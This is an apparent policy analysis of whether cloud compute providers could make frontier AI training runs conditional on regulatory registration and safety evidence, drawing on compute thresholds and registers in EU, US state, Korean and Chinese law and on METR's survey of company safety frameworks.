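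A developer that already takes safety seriously would have the evidence anyway, so the requirement would change little for it. The developers that most need pressure are also the most likely to switch providers or sign whatever they are given. The requirement would most plausibly make a difference at companies in between, where some staff want more testing and others want to start on time. A provider's deadline would give the cautious staff an argument that their managers could not easily ignore. This seems realistic, but nobody has tried it with AI developers.

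Of the ways developers could avoid these requirements, moving abroad is the hardest to prevent. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers' access to cloud chips partly because those customers would find computing power elsewhere or build their own, leaving the United States with less business and less oversight. The remote-access rule suggests a partial remedy, since it uses foreign data centres' need for American chips to regulate them. Belfield would do the same for safety by denying advanced chips to countries that lack a certified system of frontier regulation. This would affect a data centre in Malaysia that depends on Nvidia, but not one in China that runs on Huawei's chips.

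## Which training runs the condition would cover

Even a condition that binds every provider needs a rule for which jobs it covers. Otherwise, a university might have to produce a safety framework before training a weather model. Existing AI laws set a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations above which a rule applies, and a provider could use one of those numbers. But the laws apply to a model, whose operations the developer can add up, whereas a provider rents out machines for a period, often without knowing which models will be trained on them.

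### The thresholds now in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most advanced, and so poses "systemic risk", once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The model's developer then takes on extra duties. (The Act calls the developer the "provider", a term that does not refer here to the data centre's owner.) Three American states use a threshold of 10^26 operations.

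| Law | Threshold | Who has the heavier duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Any developer above the threshold that puts the model on the EU market | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | 10^26 | The same | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | The same | From 1 January 2027 |

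These thresholds have exceptions and can change. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, and that a developer above 10^25 can argue for an exemption. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) recounts that New York's law originally covered only models that had also cost more than $100 million in computing power, but legislators dropped the cost test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a definition of catastrophic risk in Illinois that is almost identical to those in the other two states.

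A training run of 10^26 operations cost roughly $70 million by a 2024 estimate, which a start-up can pay from investors' money before it has any sales. Because of the revenue test in California's law, that start-up must publish a basic report when it releases the model but does not need a safety framework. A provider that asked only for what the law requires would therefore ask the least of new developers, whose practices are not yet known.

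Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold within months, and noted that the Commission had not committed to updating it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a threshold review among that year's priorities, and MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* mentions a planned briefing for national governments. The July 2026 amendment of the AI Act postponed other duties but left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus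 on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A provider that tied its condition to the EU threshold might soon have to revise the condition.

### Counting the operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer two ways to estimate a total. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the number of operations, N the number of accelerators, L the duration in seconds, and H each accelerator's peak speed in operations per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak the job achieves on average. It is always below 100% because accelerators spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

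A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, performs 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second at 35% utilisation. At that rate it would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in a little over three days and 10^26 in about 33 days. At 50% utilisation, which the Commission assumes in its own examples, it would reach 10^26 in 23 days.

The Commission's other method estimates training compute, C, from the model itself. For many language models, C is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) the model trains on. The factor of six is the sum of roughly two operations per weight to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with a trillion weights reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The formula works for "dense" models, which use all their weights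 on every token.

A developer can do that second calculation as soon as it has settled on a model size and a dataset. A provider knows neither. It does know how many accelerators it has supplied and for how long, but its figure for utilisation may be a guess.

Neither estimate is exact. The Commission accepts an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations, which is under the EU threshold, might really use 1.04 × 10^25, which is just over it. A provider could allow for this by asking for evidence at three quarters of the legal threshold, though it would then also question a few developers that the law doesn't cover. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, a point that SB 1047 left open. Training with 8-bit numbers, which many chips process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, can therefore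 reach a threshold in about half the time.

### Whether size is a fair measure of risk

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends thresholds based on training compute, and several of its reasons apply well to compute providers. A developer can estimate a run's total compute before training starts, but cannot do the same for the model's test scores. A provider can check compute usage without seeing the developer's code or data. Cheating is hard because using less compute with the same method usually produces a worse model. Since large runs are expensive, the rule would mostly not affect small companies and universities.

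The main objection to a threshold based on training operations is that their number is only indirectly linked to harm. More computing power lowers a model's error on its training task, lower error usually brings new abilities, and new abilities may bring danger, but each of these three links is imprecise. Researchers have found tasks on which larger models did worse, at least for a while, and abilities that seemed to arrive in jumps. The danger also depends on who uses the model and how well others can defend themselves. Heim and Koessler accept this objection and call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use a threshold only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look. The EU similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks, without treating their size as evidence of wrongdoing.

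Most rules would examine a model more closely by testing its abilities, but a provider that acts before training has no model to test. It has to base the condition on either the size of the run or facts about the company, such as its revenue or how its previous model performed. Size is probably the better trigger, because a new company has no previous model and may have no revenue.

Heim and Koessler also argue that stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds. That seems right for providers. A developer can supply a registration receipt with little effort, so a threshold of 10^25 operations would be tolerable. A threshold of 10^26 would be easier to justify if the provider withheld a cluster until an outside expert had examined the evidence.

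#### Efficiency gains

Better algorithms could quickly make a fixed threshold less effective. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of operations needed for a given ability halves every year. An ability that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 next year and 5 × 10^25 the year after, when a developer could reach it without passing the American threshold.

How much this matters depends on what the condition is for. If it is meant to catch abilities that no model has had before, the threshold still works, because the first developer to reach a new ability will usually have used a very large run. By the time later developers reach it, testers understand it better and defenders have had time to prepare. But if the condition is meant to catch a particular ability, such as helping somebody make a pathogen, the tenth model to have it may be as dangerous as the first, and a fixed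 threshold will miss more of these models every year.

One drawback of lowering the threshold to keep up is that it would cover more and smaller companies. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so the number of such companies would grow even if the threshold stayed the same. They see reasons to raise the threshold and reasons to lower it, and do not claim to know which will prove stronger.

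*California SB 53* (2025) requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute provider would most need definitions with these two properties.

### Training that does not happen in one run

In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised counting only the computing power used in pre-training. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) typically used about 1% as much, and developers repeat it so often that recounting each time would be a nuisance. Reinforcement learning has weakened that argument. xAI's chart at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 showed that reinforcement learning used about as much computing power as pre-training.

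Current laws count more than the computing power used for pre-training. California's total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material modification, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois also counts material modifications. The EU also counts the generation of private synthetic data, which is training material that a model writes. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count. The European Commission excludes computing power used for safety tests, failed experiments, and auxiliary models such as those that score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

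Counting compute across all stages of training is sensible, but it makes a provider's task harder. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training at one provider and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning at another. The model's total passes 10^26, although neither job does on its own. If the developer planned both stages from the start, California's law covers it from the day training begins, because the definition includes a developer that "intends to use" that much. If it decided on the second stage only after seeing the results of the first, it crosses the threshold halfway through the reinforcement learning, at a provider that may never have asked it for an attestation. A provider therefore has to ask for the model's planned total across all stages and suppliers, and require the developer to report any change of plan.

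Developers have ordinary reasons to divide their work among providers, such as price, availability and avoiding dependence on one supplier. Each provider then sees only its own share, and providers that compete with each other may be reluctant to share information. A regulator that received reports from all of them could add up the total. Without such a regulator, the condition would reliably cover only developers that declared their plans honestly. Splitting is less of a problem for pre-training, the largest stage, because it runs best on accelerators with very fast connections between them and so tends to stay in a few places.

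#### Models made from other models

In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, known as the parent. New York's original law covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but the amended version does not. The European Commission does not count the parent's training toward the smaller model's total. A distilled model that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train would exceed the EU threshold but fall well short of the American ones, even if its parent had taken ten times as many.

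The gap matters little when one developer trains both the parent and the student model, since a provider would already have asked for evidence before the parent's run. It is more serious when another developer trained the parent, because the student's developer gets much of the parent's ability without a provider ever asking it for evidence.

A developer can also start from another company's published weights and continue training. California's law counts the compute from the original run and later modifications together, so the resulting model may well be a frontier model. But it defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute to train the model, and a company that added a tenth of the total has not. The EU's rule is clearer, because a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the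 original training compute. A provider could apply the same fraction if it knew the size of the original run, which developers do not always publish.

### When "before the run" is

The European Commission treats the large pre-training run as the start of a model's life and expects the developer to estimate the model's total training compute before that run begins. Smaller experimental runs may come earlier. The developer knows when the large run will start, but the compute provider may not, because it sold the capacity long before.

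Recent contracts show how a deal for computing power differs from a training run. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing power from Amazon Web Services over seven years, both to run ChatGPT and to train new models, with the initial capacity due by the end of 2026. A month earlier Anthropic had announced access to up to a million of Google's own accelerators, with more than a gigawatt of capacity arriving during 2026. In January 2026 OpenAI arranged 750 megawatts from the chipmaker Cerebras, in stages through 2028, chiefly to answer users faster. A provider in such a deal knows the customer, the quantity and the delivery dates, but not which models the customer will train, and the customer probably does not know either when it signs. The cluster in the worked example could complete eleven runs of 10^26 operations in a year.

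A provider could ask for evidence when it signs the contract, when it delivers the machines, or when the developer declares that a run is about to start.

When it signs the contract, the developer can show only facts about itself, such as who owns it and whether it has a safety framework. That evidence may be more than a year old by the time a large run begins. The contract should still require the developer to provide evidence later and allow the provider to withhold capacity if it provides none.

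The provider controls delivery, so a check at that point does not depend on the developer's word. The provider could require evidence before one customer's connected cluster grew beyond about 37,000 accelerators of the kind in the worked example, enough to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days at 35% utilisation. This would also catch some customers who only want to serve finished models, but that is a minor inconvenience. The larger weakness is that delivery happens once, and the developer may start its fourth run on the same machines two years later without triggering another check.

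A declared start fits the purpose best, because the developer can hand over evidence about that particular run. But it relies on the developer to declare the run, and it comes when refusing is most expensive. At $1.80 per accelerator-hour, the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, 100,000 idle accelerators cost $4.3 million a day, and both sides would be tempted to accept whatever paperwork was ready. A deadline several weeks before the start would remove much of that pressure.

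Given these trade-offs, I would favour putting the duty in the contract, asking for company-wide evidence at delivery and run-specific evidence at the start of each declared run, and treating an undeclared run as a breach. Existing contracts would not include these terms. A seven-year agreement from 2025 runs until 2032, and unless it lets the provider change its terms, adding the condition requires either the customer's consent or a law that overrides the contract.

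### Developers that own their data centres

Google, Meta and xAI all train on their own machines, including the Colossus cluster that xAI built in Memphis for its Grok models. A condition that applied only to rented compute would therefore miss several leading developers. Developers rarely disclose where a particular run took place, so any estimate of how much training happens on owned rather than rented machines would be largely guesswork.

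Applying the condition only to customers' runs would be unfair to developers that rent compute. Google, for example, would have to demand evidence before Anthropic's runs but not before its own, even though the two companies compete. Over time, the rule would also give developers a reason to build their own data centres, where they would not have to provide evidence.

When a company trains a model in its own data centres, the division running them would ask the division training the model for the same evidence. An engineer who receives none has grounds to object, but the chief executive can overrule either division, so someone outside the company still has to see the evidence before the run. California, New York and Illinois put their duties on the developer, whoever owns the chips, so a law could require this outside check without deciding whether the company counts as a compute provider.

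Ownership can also be hard to determine. In October 2025 Meta sold most of its planned Hyperion data centre in Louisiana to funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl and arranged to lease it back. Meta still uses the computers. A landlord could write a safety clause into the lease, but it would not see the computing jobs and would have little ability to stop them. The condition should therefore fall on whoever operates the machines. Meta also agreed in September 2025 to buy up to $14.2 billion of capacity from the cloud company CoreWeave, so even a company that runs its own data centres would have to meet an outside provider's condition for part of its work.

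### Providers in countries without the rule

A national rule could also cover training runs abroad. Heim and colleagues focus on the company that owns and operates a data centre rather than on its location. Under that approach, an American provider would apply the condition at its sites in Malaysia or the Gulf as well as in Virginia. Heim and colleagues warn that such oversight could affect American providers' ability to sell abroad, including to foreign governments, which may not want their cloud supplier reporting to the US government.

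For the remaining group, foreign companies that run their own sites, the laws on developers reach further than a rule on providers could. Crowell & Moring points out that the three state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever it is based, and the EU's duties likewise apply to models on the European market. A developer that trained in a country without the condition would avoid the outside check before training, but it would still have those duties if it wanted customers in California or Germany.

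Developers are out of reach if they do not need these markets, for example because they sell only at home or keep the model for internal use. Only the government of the country where the machines are located can impose a condition on these developers directly, although export controls on chips give other governments some influence.

Providers that operate in several countries face different legal thresholds. A run of 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU threshold and below the American ones, and the EU's duties depend on whether the developer means to sell the model in Europe, which the provider can learn only by asking. A provider could avoid working out which laws apply by setting one compute threshold for all its customers and asking every developer above it for the same evidence. A developer with no legal duty to register would then need to provide a document other than proof of registration.

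## Registration with a regulator as a precondition

Proof of registration is the easiest evidence for a compute provider to check. The regulator either has an entry for the developer or does not, and the developer cannot alter the regulator's record. With a public register, a clerk could do the check in a minute without seeing any code or judging whether the training plan is sensible. If the register is closed, the developer can show the provider a receipt from the regulator.

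Requiring registration works only if the register covers the developer, has an entry before training starts, and either is open to outsiders or issues receipts. As of December 2026, no register clearly meets all three conditions.

### The EU's notification duty

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model meets the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text as of July 2026, requires this within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second trigger matters most to a compute provider because it can apply before training. According to the recital (an explanatory paragraph in the Act) behind this wording, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers can know that a model will cross the threshold before they finish training it, because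 training takes a lot of planning and they allocate computing power in advance.

Even so, the notification can lawfully arrive too late to serve as a precondition. If a developer settles its estimate on the day the run begins, it has 14 days to notify, but the cluster of 100,000 accelerators in the earlier example would pass 10^25 operations in a little over three days. A provider that required the receipt on the first day would be turning away a developer that had broken no law. Nothing in Article 52 prevents a developer from notifying early, so a contract could require early notification.

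The notification has to show that the model meets the threshold, which in practice means giving an account of the model's size. A developer may also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject that argument. Neither the notification nor the argument has to describe any safety measures.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It sets no deadline for the first list, and it is unclear whether the Commission has published one. Even a complete list would be of limited use to a compute provider, because it names models the Commission has already classified, and the model to be trained may not have a name yet. The Commission could also omit an unannounced model to protect trade secrets. A copy of the notification and the Commission's acknowledgement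 would be better evidence, but Article 52 gives the compute provider no way to confirm with the Commission that these are genuine.

### New York's register of developers

New York's RAISE Act comes closest to what a compute provider would need. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" wholly or partly in the state without a current disclosure statement, according to the official text of section 1428, New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). Developers file the statement with DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services that must publish a list of those that have filed. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The publication duty takes effect with the rest of the section, so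 a provider should be able to consult the list in 2027.

The statement is short and lists the developer's names and addresses, three contacts, and its main owners. For a private company, the main owners are everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more or has held one in the past five years. The developer also pays a share of what the state spends on running the scheme. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes hands or another reported fact changes materially. The ownership details would help a provider with export controls, where it needs to know who owns a customer. The published list must leave out the contacts, but the section does not make clear whether it will include the owners.

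Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* interprets the law as requiring developers to file before development, deployment or operation, because the word "develop" comes first in the prohibition. Developers would then have to register before training, as a provider's condition requires. However, the law covers development only if it happens at least partly in New York. A company that designs and trains a model in Texas, with no staff in New York, would apparently not have to file until it offers the model there. It would usually register earlier for another reason, such as an older model already on sale in the state, but a provider cannot assume so.

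The register also lists companies rather than training runs. Once a developer has filed, it stays on the list for up to two years, so a provider checking the register would get the same answer for every run the developer starts in that time.

DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 a day for not filing, after notice and a hearing, on top of any unpaid share of the costs. At the rental price used earlier, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators costs that much about every 20 seconds. Other failures, including not publishing a required document or not following the developer's own safety framework, carry penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state may also take action over non-registration, but that a spokesperson would not explain how. A compute provider's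 refusal would cost a developer far more than the fine, so in this case a provider's registration requirement would strengthen the public rule.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law took effect on 22 January 2026 and, according to Jie (2026), made the country the first to set formal legal safety requirements for frontier AI. The requirements apply to "high-performance" AI, for which the government set a threshold of 10^26 operations. Cooley (2026) lists the possible duties as a risk management plan, measures to protect users throughout the system's life, and reports to the government.

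The law firm Shin & Kim says these duties apply when a company offers the AI, and that either the company or a government agency can identify a system's category. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, likewise advises American companies to assess compliance before launch. This timing protects Korean users, but a developer that has not launched anything would have no document to show a compute provider.

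The Act also does not appear to create a public register of developers or models. The closest equivalent is a requirement that foreign companies above a certain size appoint a representative in Korea. The representative could be a company or a law firm, according to an Asia Business Daily report on the 2025 draft of the detailed rules. The appointment shows that a foreign developer has an address for official letters, but not that it has declared a model. The ministry in charge has also announced a grace period of at least a year for investigations, so few outsiders will have seen the system tested.

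### Covered frontier models under Executive Order 14409

At the federal level, the United States has a designation procedure that outsiders cannot see. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) told agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask for that decision while a model is under development, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners.

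All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or permit for developing or releasing models. The administration finished the framework for carrying out the order in August 2026 but had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still described uncertainty about which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Conner calls it a de facto licensing system, despite the order's wording.

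Even if a developer could show its provider a designation, the provider would learn that the model was good at hacking, but not how well the developer controlled it. The lack of a designation would be even harder to interpret, since the developer might not have asked for one. Some developers also have testing agreements with the Commerce Department, whose AI centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Those agreements show that a developer cooperates with the government, but they too are voluntary.

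De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export controls have long had public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government's methods of assessment have stayed classified. She suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, so developers can tell whether they face a review. A compute provider could use the same screen.

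| Regime | Who registers or notifies | When | What an outsider can see in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer of a model above 10^25 operations for the EU market | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing that it will | Possibly nothing; the Act requires a list of models |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | By 1 January 2027, then before developing or deploying a model in the state | Nothing until the state publishes its list |
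| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No general register; some foreign companies name a representative | Around market entry | No public register of models |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Any developer that volunteers | During development or before release | Nothing |

### Duties that begin too late

Most of these laws aim to protect the public from models in use, so it makes sense that their duties start around release. That is months too late for a condition on training. Suppose a run starts on 1 March, passes 10^26 operations 33 days later and ends in June, and the model is released in October. A developer following the Korean rules might first have something to declare in the autumn. Under the EU's rules, a developer that settled its compute estimate on the first day could notify the Commission as late as mid-March. In New York, the timing depends on whether any of the development happens in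 the state.

If a legal duty begins only when a model crosses a compute threshold, it does not yet apply at the start of a run, when the model has used no operations. If a provider asked at that point only whether the developer had met its legal duties, the developer could always truthfully say yes. A month later the answer might be different, but by then the provider could only interrupt the run, not refuse to start it.

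Legislators can fix this by tying the duty to what the developer plans. The EU's "becomes known" wording does so, and New York's definition of a frontier developer includes companies that intend to use the threshold amount of computing power. But developers can easily misstate their intentions. One that plans a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations can say that it plans 9 × 10^25 and will reconsider later. The provider can partly check such a claim because it knows how many accelerators the customer has booked and for how long. If the booking is easily enough for 2 × 10^26 operations, the provider can ask why the developer needs so much.

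### China's website filing system

Since March 2005, China has made registration a condition of service for non-commercial websites, such as a company's home page or a personal blog. Article 18 of a Ministry of Information Industry order forbids companies that connect sites to the internet, including hosting companies, from serving any organisation or person running such a site without registering it. If the provincial regulator orders a site to close, the company must stop serving it immediately. The fine for a breach is 10,000 yuan, about $1,200 when the order took effect. Hosting companies also need a telecoms licence from the same authorities, and they probably worry more about losing it than about the fine.

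A site's owner submits identity documents and details of the site, usually through the hosting company, which checks them first. The regulator has 20 working days to issue a filing number once the documents are complete. The owner must display the number at the foot of the home page, with a link to the ministry's public lookup page, so a hosting company or visitor can check it in seconds. Large Chinese cloud companies routinely block sites on their mainland servers that lack a number. Neither the hosting company nor the regulator assesses whether the site is accurate, lawful or safe before the regulator issues the number.

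The system evidently gets sites registered, since an ordinary site on a server in mainland China can hardly operate without a registration number. In 2023 the government extended the approach to mobile apps, and app stores are among the companies that must refuse unregistered ones.

The filing requirement's effect on conduct is much less clear. The official count of Chinese websites fell from 3.23 million to 1.91 million during 2010, when regulators were tightening identity checks by hosting companies. But officials were also closing pornographic sites that year and had stopped individuals from registering names ending in .cn, so it is uncertain how much of the fall was due to filing. Some owners avoid the rule by hosting their sites in Hong Kong or abroad and accepting slower connections. Others have bought web addresses that came with an old filing, or filed as a harmless blog and changed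 the contents afterwards, so regulators still have to find violations themselves, even though filing gives them the name of someone to pursue.

The system would be easier to copy for frontier training, because a regulator would deal with perhaps a few dozen developers instead of millions of site owners, and moving a cluster of 100,000 accelerators abroad is much harder than moving a website. However, officials can also use the filing system for censorship by taking a publisher offline through its supplier. An AI register would give them similar power over developers if they could strike a company off it at will. A sensible version would require the regulator to accept any complete filing within a fixed time and let developers appeal against removal.

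China has a register closer to AI. Since 2023 it has required many generative AI services to file with the authorities before they open to the public, and the authorities publish lists of those that have filed. That duty also begins around release, so before a training run a compute provider would be checking filings for the company's earlier products.

### Importers and representatives under the AI Act

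The AI Act contains a model for private checks of documents. Before an importer brings a high-risk AI system to the EU market, such as software for screening job applicants, it must check that the developer has carried out the required assessment, written the technical documentation and appointed a representative in the EU. It must also check that the system bears the CE mark and comes with a declaration of conformity. The importer does not have to repeat the assessment, but it must hold the system back if it has sufficient reason to think the system breaks the rules or the documents are false. These duties belong to the high-risk rules, which legislators postponed to December 2027, and to August 2028 for some products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

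The importer's checks are a reasonable template for a compute provider because they cover whether a document exists, not how good it is, except where a problem is obvious. A provider should not be able to accept a notification that names the wrong company, or gives a model size that the booking plainly contradicts, just because the form is complete.

A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, with some exceptions for openly licensed models. The representative must verify that the required documentation exists and that the developer has met its obligations, and must keep copies for the authorities for ten years. If it has reason to believe the developer is breaking the EU AI Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, why.

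The developer chooses and pays its representative, which is a strong reason to doubt that the representative will scrutinize it closely. But a duty like the representative's, to resign and explain why, could work well for compute providers. At present, a provider that refuses a developer may lose it to a rival that never learns the reasons. If the provider also reported refusals for missing registration to the regulator, the developer would gain less by switching. Such reports would avoid some of the antitrust difficulty too, because competitors would be informing the authorities rather than each other.

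Both of these duties arise when a product reaches the market, which again leaves the training run untouched.

### A registered developer that breaks its duties

Section 1428 does not remove a developer from New York's list for breaking other parts of the RAISE Act, so a provider that checks only the list could start a run for a developer that is violating its own safety framework. For example, a developer could file and publish a framework in January, then skip half the required tests in June, and the provider would still find it listed in July. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that she announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

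The EU offers little more. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as 24 August. One set of requests concerned safety and security. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not name the recipients of the safety requests, so a compute provider would not know whether a customer was among them.

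Regulators could publish each developer's standing alongside its name, as company registries do when they certify that a firm has filed its accounts. The entry might show any violation that a regulator has found and the developer has not yet corrected. It should not show open investigations, because a developer could then lose its cluster over an unproven complaint, perhaps from a competitor.

If bad standing with the regulator stops a training run, registration has become a licence. Some supporters may want that, but it needs the safeguards of a licence, including a hearing and an appeal. De Mooy describes a federal process without them, in which the government applied pressure with no published criteria or defined timelines, during a period that included a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order. Under a milder rule, the provider would respond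 to an uncorrected violation by asking for more evidence instead of refusing the run.

### A newcomer with no model

A start-up that has raised $1 billion, earned nothing, and wants to train its first model with 2 × 10^26 operations would not have to register in New York. The registration duty applies only to developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The start-up would become a frontier developer as soon as it began training, and would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a basic report on release. Without registration, DIGIT might first hear of it through an incident report.

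A provider would find it hard to defend either requiring a New York filing from the start-up or waiving it. If it insisted on the filing, it would have to turn the start-up away for lacking a document that the law does not require it to have, while large competitors would face no such obstacle. Waiving the condition would mean asking nothing of the customer the provider knew least about.

The EU's rule handles this case better because it has no revenue test. The start-up would notify the Commission once it knew that its model would cross 10^25, provided it meant to offer the model in Europe. For developers that no such rule covers, the simplest route is for a regulator to let them register themselves and their planned runs voluntarily. Until a regulator does so, a provider could accept a signed statement naming the laws that the developer has checked, the reason each does not apply, and a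 date by which it expects that to change. Such a statement is only a self-attestation, but the provider could easily check parts of it, such as whether the start-up belongs to a group with $500 million in revenue.

### What registration proves about safety

A registration receipt proves that the developer made a declaration, but not that it has tested anything or that its security would prevent theft. The state can also check little from the filing alone. New York has set up a research centre to test advanced systems independently, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which excludes unreleased models.

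Registering is also so easy that it doesn't reliably separate careful developers from reckless ones. Suppose 18 of 20 developers are careful and two are reckless. If all the careful ones and one of the reckless ones register, a registered developer still has a 1 in 19 chance of being reckless, down from 1 in 10 before the check, while the unregistered developer is certainly reckless. A missing registration is therefore much stronger evidence of recklessness than a valid one is of care, but only where the law clearly required the developer to register.

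The larger benefit goes to the regulator. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach behind California's SB 53, which New York and Illinois have followed, as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. A regulator cannot verify the claims of a company it does not know exists. If every provider refused unregistered customers, the regulator would at least know the address and owners of the company behind each large rented run, and who there must answer its enquiries. This information would be useful after an accident, and honest developers could supply it easily.

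## What a developer can state before the model exists

Registration identifies the developer, but a provider has to ask for more to learn anything about safety. Before pre-training there is no model to test, so the developer can't yet supply evaluation results, the natural thing to request, which show what a model can do and how it behaves.

Reinforcement learning is a partial exception because the developer already has a pre-trained checkpoint. A provider that hosts only the reinforcement learning should ask for test results from that checkpoint, although the run will change the model.

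A developer that has not started pre-training can still make true statements about five things:

- its safety framework, which applies to all its models;
- its plan for this run;
- its forecast of what the new model will be able to do;
- test results for its earlier models;
- the people who can stop the run.

The training plan is the simplest attestation. It would give the expected number of operations across all stages, the start date, the broad subjects in the training data, the tools the model will have during reinforcement learning, and the points at which the developer will pause to test. A provider can compare the number of operations with the compute the developer has booked, but has to trust the rest until an auditor can compare the plan with the actual run.

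### What safety frameworks contain

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in the December edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The report identifies nine elements and counts how many frameworks contain each one. The table shows these counts alongside those in the March edition.

| Element | What the company sets out | March 2025 | December 2025 |
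|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would pose a severe risk | 9 | 9 |
| Security of model weights | How it will prevent theft of the weights | 11 | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | How it will prevent misuse of a released model | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it would hold back a model | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it would stop building a model | 7 | 8 |
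| Full elicitation | How its tests will bring out everything the model can do | 7 | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often it will test | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | Who oversees the framework | 10 | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the framework | 12 | 12 |

A compute provider would care most about the conditions under which a developer would halt development. As of December 2025, METR could identify no such conditions for Naver, Cohere, Amazon or xAI. Amazon is one of the largest compute providers, so if it had required customers to state these conditions, it would have been asking for a commitment that its own framework lacked.

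In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process through connected equipment with no human involved. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before deployment, and for a Critical model during development too. The useful question before a run is therefore whether the model might become Critical during training.

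The frameworks also changed in ways that the counts don't show. Nine frameworks specified the timing of tests in both months, but xAI's was among them only in March and Meta's only in December. The OpenAI text that METR quoted in March allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below after safeguards. The later version replaced that rule with the requirement for safeguards during development, and OpenAI no longer listed persuasion among the risks it tracked. OpenAI could have truthfully attested in both months that it had published a safety framework.

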